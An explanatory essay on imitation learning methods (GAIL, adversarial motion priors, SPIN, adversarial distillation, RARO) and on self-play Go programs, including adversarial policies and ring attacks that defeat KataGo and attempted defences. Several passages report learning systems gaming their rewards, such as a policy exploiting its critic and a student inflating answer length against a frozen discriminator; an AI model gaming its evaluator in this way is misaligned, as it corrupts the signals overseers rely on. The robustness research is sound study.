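Recordings of a skilled person can replace a definition of good driving or good writing, just as a collection of photographs can replace a definition of realism. An experienced driver slows down near a school and avoids jolting the passengers, but would struggle to say how much reward each habit should earn. *Imitation learning* trains a policy from such recordings, which list the *states* (situations) the expert met and the action they took in each, but no rewards.

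### How copying goes wrong

The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state. It works in states that resemble those in the recordings. But the network's actions determine which states come next, so a small error can lead to a state the expert never met. The network has no example to follow there and will probably make a larger error.

Suppose an expert keeps a car in the centre of the lane for 100 steps. A cloned policy does the same, except that at each step in the centre it has a 1 percent chance of swerving to the edge of the road. No recording shows how to return from the edge, so the policy stays there. If it could recover at once, it would be off course for an average of one step. Without recovery, the average is about 37 steps, and over a 200-step drive it is about 114. Recording more drives helps only slowly, because a good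 driver rarely goes to the edge.

### Why the expert's reward is ambiguous

*Inverse reinforcement learning* first infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. The reward applies to whole courses of action, so the learner can discover that returning to the centre increases its reward.

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who stops at every red light may want to avoid collisions or only to avoid fines. A reward of zero for everything also fits the recordings, because it makes every policy optimal. These rewards all fit the recorded drives, but they differ on how to drive at an empty crossing at night with no camera.

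An algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from a rule that picks a cost (a reward with its sign reversed) that is low for the expert and high for other policies. Many such algorithms are very slow because they run reinforcement learning again for each candidate cost. Ho and Ermon ask why an algorithm should look for a cost at all if the aim is only to imitate the expert.

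### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Their method, known as GAIL, compares policies by their *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × sum over steps t of γ^t × P(state at step t is s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. In the driving example, the weights add up to 100 for an endless drive with γ = 0.99. All of the expert's weight is on "in the centre, steer straight". The cloned policy has only about half its weight there and nearly all the rest at the edge of the road, even though it agrees with the expert 99 percent of the time in the states the expert visits.

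The total reward of any policy is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure therefore gets the same total reward as the expert under every possible reward function, including the unknown one. The ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter as long as the learner stays in the same environment.

Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward and then training on it amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's. A penalty on the candidate rewards determines how the algorithm measures closeness. With no penalty the match would have to be exact, which is useless when a few recordings cover a tiny share of all states, because the learner could never enter any other state. They chose a penalty that turns the distance into the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same quantity that the best discriminator measures in a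 GAN. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator D to give high values to the learner's state-action pairs and low values to the expert's.
3. Treat log D(s, a) as a cost, and use reinforcement learning to move the policy a limited distance towards a lower total cost.

An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient with respect to every pixel. Here, the states a policy reaches also depend on the environment, which the program cannot differentiate through. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by trying actions and learning from the results. It also fixes the weakness of cloning, because the penalty for an action includes the penalties for everything that follows. A swerve receives a large penalty because it leads to many later steps at the edge of the road, which the discriminator easily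 recognises as the learner's.

In 2016 Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert policy on each task's true reward, so they could score the imitators on that reward, which the imitators never saw. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
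| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

The first four tasks require a simulated body to move forward, and GAIL did far better than cloning on all of them. On Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, cloning did better, and GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than acting at random. Cloning may have done better there because reaching is brief, so its errors have little time to compound.

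GAIL needs few expert demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On the Humanoid task, it trained for 1,500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million pairs in total. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much interaction as it took to train the experts on the true reward.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does not recover the expert's reward function. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning for this reason. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so the final discriminator cannot serve as a reward in a new environment.

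### Motion clips as a definition of style

A video of someone walking shows positions but not muscle forces, so it contains states without actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) adapted the method to such data by having the discriminator classify pairs of consecutive states.

Animators have long looked for a formula for natural movement, and rules such as symmetry or least effort fit only some motions. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, replace the formula with an *adversarial motion prior*, a discriminator that compares a simulated character's movements with a set of motion clips. The designer still writes a simple reward for the task, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed, and the character's total reward is

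0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

The discriminator learns to output 1 for the clips and −1 for the character. The style reward is 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)², where D is the discriminator's output, or zero if that is negative. The character therefore receives 1 for a movement classified as real (D = 1), 0.75 for one scored halfway between real and fake (D = 0), and 0 for one classified as fake (D = −1).

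In one task, the character had to hit a distant target. Each clip showed people either walking or punching, but the character learned to walk up to the target and punch it. A character trained with clips of people getting up from the ground learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forwards, although no clip showed this. Earlier systems usually needed a separate planner to choose which clip to follow at each moment.

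Peng and colleagues also used adversarial training to imitate one clip at a time, and compared it with an older method that follows the clip pose by pose under a hand-designed error measure. The older method came closer to the clip in 18 of 20 motions, though often by only a centimetre or two per joint. The adversarial method failed worst on the front flip, where the character learned to shuffle forwards without falling because that was easier to discover than the flip. It was also prone to mode collapse with large sets of clips. The penalty on the discriminator's slope at real data, which Mescheder and colleagues had proposed for images, did the most to stabilise training. Without it, performance fluctuated widely.

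*TAD* (2026) applies a learned discriminator to robot control. A student model, which turns images and instructions into robot actions, learns from a fixed set of trajectories recorded from a teacher model. The discriminator computes the reward from observed features of the robot.

### Fine-tuning a language model against its earlier versions

Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a language model on examples, is a form of behavioural cloning. The model sees the expert's text up to some point and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In use, however, it continues its own text. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that this creates the same mismatch between training and use as in the driving example.

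Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, propose a method called SPIN that needs only the original examples. In each round the current model answers the prompts in the dataset. A copy of it then trains to prefer the expert's answers to the current model's answers, and takes its place for the next round. The copy minimises

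average of ℓ( λ log[p_new(y) / p_old(y)] − λ log[p_new(y′) / p_old(y′)] ), with ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t))

where y is the expert's answer, y′ is the old model's answer, p is the probability that a model gives to an answer, and λ controls the size of the change. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the copy doubles the probability of the expert's answer and halves that of the old model's, the loss with λ = 1 falls to log 1.25, about 0.22.

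The method uses λ log(p_new / p_old) in place of a separate discriminator, because this quantity is high for answers that look more like the expert's than like the old model's. Chen and colleagues proved that if the model can reproduce the distribution of expert answers, that distribution is the only one at which training stops for every λ.

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on UltraChat, a set of chat dialogues, and gave SPIN 50,000 prompts from the same set. The average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with smaller gains each round, while further ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point. After two rounds, SPIN scored higher than a version of the model trained on about 62,000 additional comparisons judged by GPT-4. They describe the examples as human data, but OpenAI models wrote the UltraChat dialogues,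 so the expert was a stronger language model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN and GAIL are versions of one game. A reward player chooses a function r, and a policy player, the language model π, chooses how to answer:

max over r, min over π: average over prompts x of [ σ( average r(x, y) over expert answers − average r(x, y) over the model's answers ) − ψ(r) ]

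The reward player is trained to widen the gap between the expert's average reward and the model's, and the model is trained to close it. σ is a function that never decreases, and ψ is a penalty on the reward. Different choices of σ and ψ give different algorithms. GAIL's choice leads to one measure of distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and SPIN's leads to another, the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

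The reward player is hard to see in SPIN because the model contains it. Suppose a model maximises a reward r with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its previous version. Its best new probability for each answer is proportional to p_old × e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β log(p_new / p_old) plus a constant for each prompt. The first term is the quantity in SPIN's loss.

Li and colleagues also proved a convergence result for the case σ(t) = t. The *duality gap* is the total that the two players could still gain by switching to their best responses, so it is zero at equilibrium. After K rounds, the gap is at most a constant times R²/√K, where R is the largest reward allowed. A smaller R therefore tightens the bound. SPIN puts no limit on R, so Li and colleagues propose SPIF, which keeps the reward between two fixed values by penalising its square.

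They compared the methods on three models over three rounds, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples. These are averages over four tests of knowledge and common sense, with SPACE as another successor to SPIN:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
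| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN performs about the same as ordinary fine-tuning here, so its large gain in 2024 may have depended on the starting model or the choice of tests. SPIF's advantage is consistent but small. The proof assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. It also covers the average of the models from all rounds, whereas engineers use the last one.

### Learning from a teacher's text

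The companies behind the strongest models often sell access to the models' text but not to the probabilities behind it. *SODA* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on that text as the dominant way to distil such a model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead train a discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. They call this generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

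The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score. It learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt higher than the student's. The student writes several answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning uses their scores as rewards, making answers that score above the group's average more likely. Before this, both networks warm up for one pass through the data, the student by ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

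Chi and colleagues trained students from two families of open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, on about 200,000 prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. GPT-4o then compared each student's answers with reference answers it wrote itself. A score of 50 means equal quality.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuned on teacher's text | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
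| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, slightly below the largest student. This is weak evidence that the student caught up, because the scale put the two models within 1.7 points of each other even before distillation. The comparison between training methods is more informative, and human annotators also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

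The size of the benefit depends on the judge. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at Meta with three other language models as judges. Averaged over four sets of prompts, GAD's lead over plain fine-tuning for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student was 0.5 points under one judge, 0.1 under another and 1.9 under the third.

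Ma and colleagues also improved GAD by filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent rounds, without enlarging the batch. A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers can stop detecting faults that no longer appear in them, and the student can then return to those faults. The change raised GAD's average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points with each of two students and under each of three judges. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

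### Learning to reason from expert answers

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A program usually can't check an essay or a financial analysis, but there are plenty of good examples of both. Cai and colleagues designed RARO to train reasoning from examples alone. It uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic reasons about this answer and the expert's, then either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

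The critic receives a reward of 1 for correctly identifying the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's. If the critic declares a tie, both receive a smaller reward. With a tie reward of 0.55, the critic gets a higher expected reward from choosing an answer only when it is more than 55 percent sure. Without the tie option, a critic facing a policy as good as the expert would have to guess at random, which would add noise to the policy's reward.

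Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. Both tasks have a program that can check answers, which the researchers used only for scoring and not for training RARO. The third task, poetry, has no such program, so GPT-5 compared the model's poems with the expert's, and the score was how often the model's poem won.

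| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters (% correct) | DeepMath, 7 billion (% correct) | Poetry, 7 billion (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Best other method without a checker | 40.4 | 49.3 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO performed nearly as well as training with a checker on Countdown and made up about 60 percent of the difference on DeepMath. On Countdown, it needed more training steps than training with a checker did, because the critic must first learn its task.

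The policy also found ways to exploit the critic, and cycled through a fixed set of tricks as the critic learned to recognise each one. Cai and colleagues therefore drew half of the critic's examples from a store of all past answers. On DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing this store cut accuracy from 41.3 to 35.4 percent, more than any other change they tried. Even with the store, rewards oscillated during training on poetry, though they rose overall.

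### Discriminators that judge by the wrong features

A discriminator's job is to identify the expert, and any feature that helps will do. Ma and colleagues proved that for a given prompt the best possible score is

log[ probability under the teacher / probability under the student ] + a constant

and quality does not appear in it. Suppose a teacher uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the student in 20 percent. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, one with bullet points scores log 16, or about 2.8, more than one without, whether or not readers find them useful.

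Chi and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a discriminator on a student's answers and then froze it. After about 300 steps of training against it, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. GAD kept updating the discriminator and did not have this problem over thousands of steps. A frozen discriminator doesn't adjust its reward as the student changes, but an updated one does. Once the student uses bullet points as often as the teacher, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the extra reward disappears, and if the student uses them more often, the reward becomes a penalty.

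Updating the discriminator prevents exaggeration, but the student still learns the teacher's habits along with its skills. Chi and colleagues also used checks other than the discriminator. When choosing which saved version of each model to report, they required a high score from GPT-4o and answers of acceptable length.

Designers can also choose the discriminator's inputs. Peng and colleagues gave theirs joint speeds and rotations and left out anything task-specific. But leaving out too much is risky, because without the joint speeds, a character that was supposed to roll could settle into a fixed pose on the ground.

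The best evidence that a discriminator can reward substance comes from RARO's mathematics results, because the program that counted correct answers was not used in training and its count did not depend on style. The chat and poetry results are weaker evidence because another language model judged most of them, and it may reward the same superficial features as the discriminator. Cai and colleagues add that their critic's written explanations do not reveal a stable standard, and that the critic may favor very different answers at different stages of training.

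### The ceiling at the expert's level

A model that imitates an expert perfectly only matches the expert. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling" on SPIN. Training can even penalize the model for writing a better answer than the expert, because that answer is still labeled as the model's and the discriminator learns to give it a lower score. Li and colleagues note that in many datasets some expert answers are no better than the model's own, or partly worse, and they designed SPIF's limit on rewards partly to reduce the harm from such examples.

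Learners do sometimes outperform the expert. With 25 demonstrations, GAIL averaged 4,840 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,463. But the adversarial game doesn't reward outperforming the expert, so a designer can't count on it. The ceiling set by the expert's performance also matters little while the learner is far below it, as a model with 7 billion parameters usually is when it imitates GPT-5.

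After training, a critic can help select answers. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each DeepMath problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO, then used the critic to run a knockout tournament between them, which raised accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 percent. The critic still selects for resemblance to the expert, so the tournament brings a model closer to the expert's level but doesn't push it beyond that level.

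A separate task reward does give the learner a reason to do things the examples don't show. Peng and colleagues' character, for instance, combined walking and punching in a way that no clip showed. But the examples can still limit the learner. In another of their tasks, the character had to match target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. It earned 90 percent of the possible task reward when trained with clips of walking, jogging and running, but 46 percent with walking clips alone. With only the walking clips it never ran, although half of its total reward depended on matching the speed.

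## Go programs that learn from their own games, and opponents trained to beat them

A learner that imitates experts usually stops near their level. Go programs have far surpassed the best human players by playing against themselves. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player removes a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. These rules serve as the external check on self-play, since a short program can apply them and determine the winner of any finished game.

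Judging an unfinished game is much harder than judging a finished one. For chess, programmers wrote evaluation formulas by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the chess program Stockfish added up weighted features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn the value of a position from games.

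Self-play is older than these programs. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon trained against itself and came to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans. The chess program Meep, which started from random weights, later beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play.

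### The training loop of AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, announced a successor that skipped the human games and started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

1. A neural network reads the board and its recent history. It outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which forecasts the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).
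2. Before each move, a *tree search* uses the network to explore possible continuations and produces new move probabilities, π. The program chooses its move from these, and it plays both sides.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π, and v towards z, in positions from recent games. The updated network guides the next games.

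The search runs many simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero. Each one starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet explored. The network evaluates that position, and its value goes into the running average of every move along the path. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √n / (1 + N)

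where Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and n is the number that have tried any move from this position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term acts as a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose there are three possible moves, c is 1, and the search has run 25 simulations.

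| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 13 | 0.10 | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| B | 0.3 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.250 | 0.150 |

The next simulation tries B, even though the network gave A a higher probability. If the averages stay the same, after 100 simulations the search has tried A 39 times, B 59 times and C twice. Each move's share of these visits is its new probability, so π is 0.39 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.02 for C. B now ranks above A, so training pushes the network towards B.

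*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) explains why this step tends to improve play. The shares of visits approximate the policy that maximises a trade-off, which *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes as

average Q under the new policy − (c/√n) × distance from the network's policy

with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. In the example, the exact solution is 0.39, 0.58 and 0.03, almost the same as the visit counts. With few simulations the penalty is heavy and the result stays near the network's first guess. With more, the highest average value counts for more, and after 1,600 simulations B would have about 86 percent of the visits. This is an improvement only if the averages are roughly right. They come from the same network, so if it misjudges a whole type of position, a longer search can repeat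 the mistake many times before it looks far enough ahead to correct it.

The loss has three terms:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π log p + k × (sum of the squared parameters)

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network forecast 0.15 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.15)², or about 0.72. The second penalises disagreement with the search. In the example it is 0.96, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.76 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The third, weighted by k, keeps the parameters small to limit overfitting. The rules of Go determine z, and everything else in the loss comes from the program itself. The search also uses the rules to work out which moves are legal and what the board looks like after each one.

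### What self-play achieved

AlphaZero, which followed within two months, used almost the same loop for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with 800 simulations per move.

| Program | Training time | Go games played | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
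| AlphaZero | 34 hours | 21 million | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish without losing any. Its short training times depended on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, which generated its training games.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Much of the final strength came from search. The larger network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

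Training also progressed without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. But the ratings came from games against other versions of the program and other Go programs, all of which had learned to play Go well. They didn't measure how the program would do against an opponent that played badly by normal standards but exploited its weaknesses.

Researchers outside DeepMind usually study that question with KataGo, an open-source program that learns in the same way. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's creator, Wu (2019), cut the computation by a factor of about 50. KataGo overtook an earlier open-source program, ELF OpenGo, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), and volunteers have since trained it much further. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in Shin's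 favor, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the handicap at about 17 points. Shin won the last two games by less than that, 4.5 and 11.5 points.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

An *adversarial policy* is a strategy that works by making one particular opponent, the victim, play badly. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, found such strategies in simulated robot games, including a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids. The victims had trained in pairs, each against random old versions of the other, for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. A new player, trained against a victim that was no longer learning, could often win just by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. However, these robots performed below human level, so their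 weaknesses might have disappeared with better play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit. Their adversary had *grey-box* access, meaning it could use the victim's network to evaluate any position but could not read the network's parameters. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

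The training resembled AlphaGo Zero's, with two changes. The adversary played against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, so it planned against what KataGo would probably do instead of how a good player would respond. The adversary started from random parameters and would have lost every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo that played without search. They moved on to later versions, and then to more search, as the adversary's win rate rose.

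The first attack exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo's rules for computer play then score the board as it stands. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing while stray enemy stones still kept most of its territory from counting. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones, so these wins depended heavily on a scoring convention. Wang and colleagues easily stopped the attack by adding a rule that KataGo may pass only when passing can't change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

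They repeated the training against the patched program and found a very different weakness, which does not depend on passing. The new adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at about 14 percent of KataGo's own training and a later estimate at 10 percent. Its results against the original KataGo were:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
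| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Without search, this version of KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes stronger than any human somewhere above 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 simulations per move, and giving it more did not help.

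### The ring strategy

The adversary first builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

Ordinary players don't fall for this. The stones inside the ring are weak, and a human who sees the ring under threat captures them to save it. The adversary otherwise plays poorly, so amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues contrast this pattern, which resembles rock-paper-scissors, with an earlier argument that such cycles should become rarer in real games as the players grow stronger.

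People can learn the strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, played the strongest program on a public Go server, a customised KataGo that the team had not trained against. The expert won 14 of 15 games, and also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have used ring attacks against at least four other Go programs. The trained adversary did less well against other programs. Without further training, it won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero, one of the programs beaten by ring attacks, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, though the best humans almost never beat either program.

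More search makes KataGo harder to exploit, but adversaries can adapt. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake at 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against longer searches set up its captures further in advance. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an adversary trained against shorter searches, so KataGo had to search deeper to detect it.

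### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

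Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence after more training, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They judged each by training new adversaries against it, since a defence trained against an attack will do well against that attack.

| Defended program | New adversary | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, as share of defender's |
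|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Ring, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, separate training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
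| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The official KataGo training continued to use attack positions, and raised their share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variants. One new adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a place where KataGo could not capture one in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo did this even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack, but another ring adversary beat the retrained network.

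In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play. Using 256 simulations, KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of games against each adversary it had trained on, and it kept its resistance to earlier ones. The last adversary still beat it with another ring, which had fewer stones inside. This makes little difference to a human, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger.

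The contest did bring some protection. A separately trained adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096, and its training had stopped making progress. The defended KataGo was somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 percent of games to the undefended version that the process had started from. The attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences, which limited how many attacks the team could train against.

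The third defence used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The program that Tseng and colleagues trained with one reached top human level with 32,768 simulations per move and won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 simulations, without having trained against it. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536. The 467 percent compute figure is misleading here because it includes the adversary's original training against KataGo. The additional training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program.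 Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play itself, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Nobody appears to have published a defence since then that holds up against newly trained adversaries. In August 2026, the former world number one Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. Ke called this a bug in the programs and not a matter of real playing strength, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remarks fit the earlier experiments, though they are not a controlled test.

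### Why a strong program can have a large weakness

A program trained by self-play learns about the positions that arise in its own games. If it misjudges every ring of stones, but rings arise in only one game in 10,000, then even fixing the error completely would change the result of at most 0.01 percent of its training games, so the training signal for fixing it is very weak. But an opponent that can steer every game towards a ring can win nearly all of them.

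Playing against a copy makes this blind spot harder to discover. If the network rates a ring as safe, so does its copy, which therefore does not attack it. The rules of Go, which are AlphaGo Zero's external check, would score such an attack correctly. The weakness comes from which games the players produce, since none of them tests the rating. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but real programs explore only a tiny part of the game and learn approximate responses to recent versions of themselves.

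Exploitability measures this worst case. If both sides play each colour equally often, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the value of the game is zero. An opponent that wins 97.3 percent of games averages 0.946 per game, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 simulations is at least 0.946, even though Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human at that setting. The world's best player needed two extra stones to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while a less famous expert using the ring strategy could give a version of it nine extra stones and still win.

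Whether such a program counts as superhuman depends on the test. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argued that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. To take account of this objection, Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program *human-robust* if there is no point in its games where an ordinarily skilled human, taking over for a few moves, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur can answer the attacks correctly almost every time.

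A copy of a Go program wins half its games against the original, so an attacker never needs more than the program's own training compute to reach that win rate. Against KataGo versions with the first two defences, adversaries won more than half their games using between 5 and 26 percent of the victim's training compute, at least at some search settings.

### How far the result applies outside Go

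Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because building a robust system should be easy there. The programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and winning is the goal both in normal play and under attack, so in principle a program can resist attacks without playing worse in normal games. They argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended uses.

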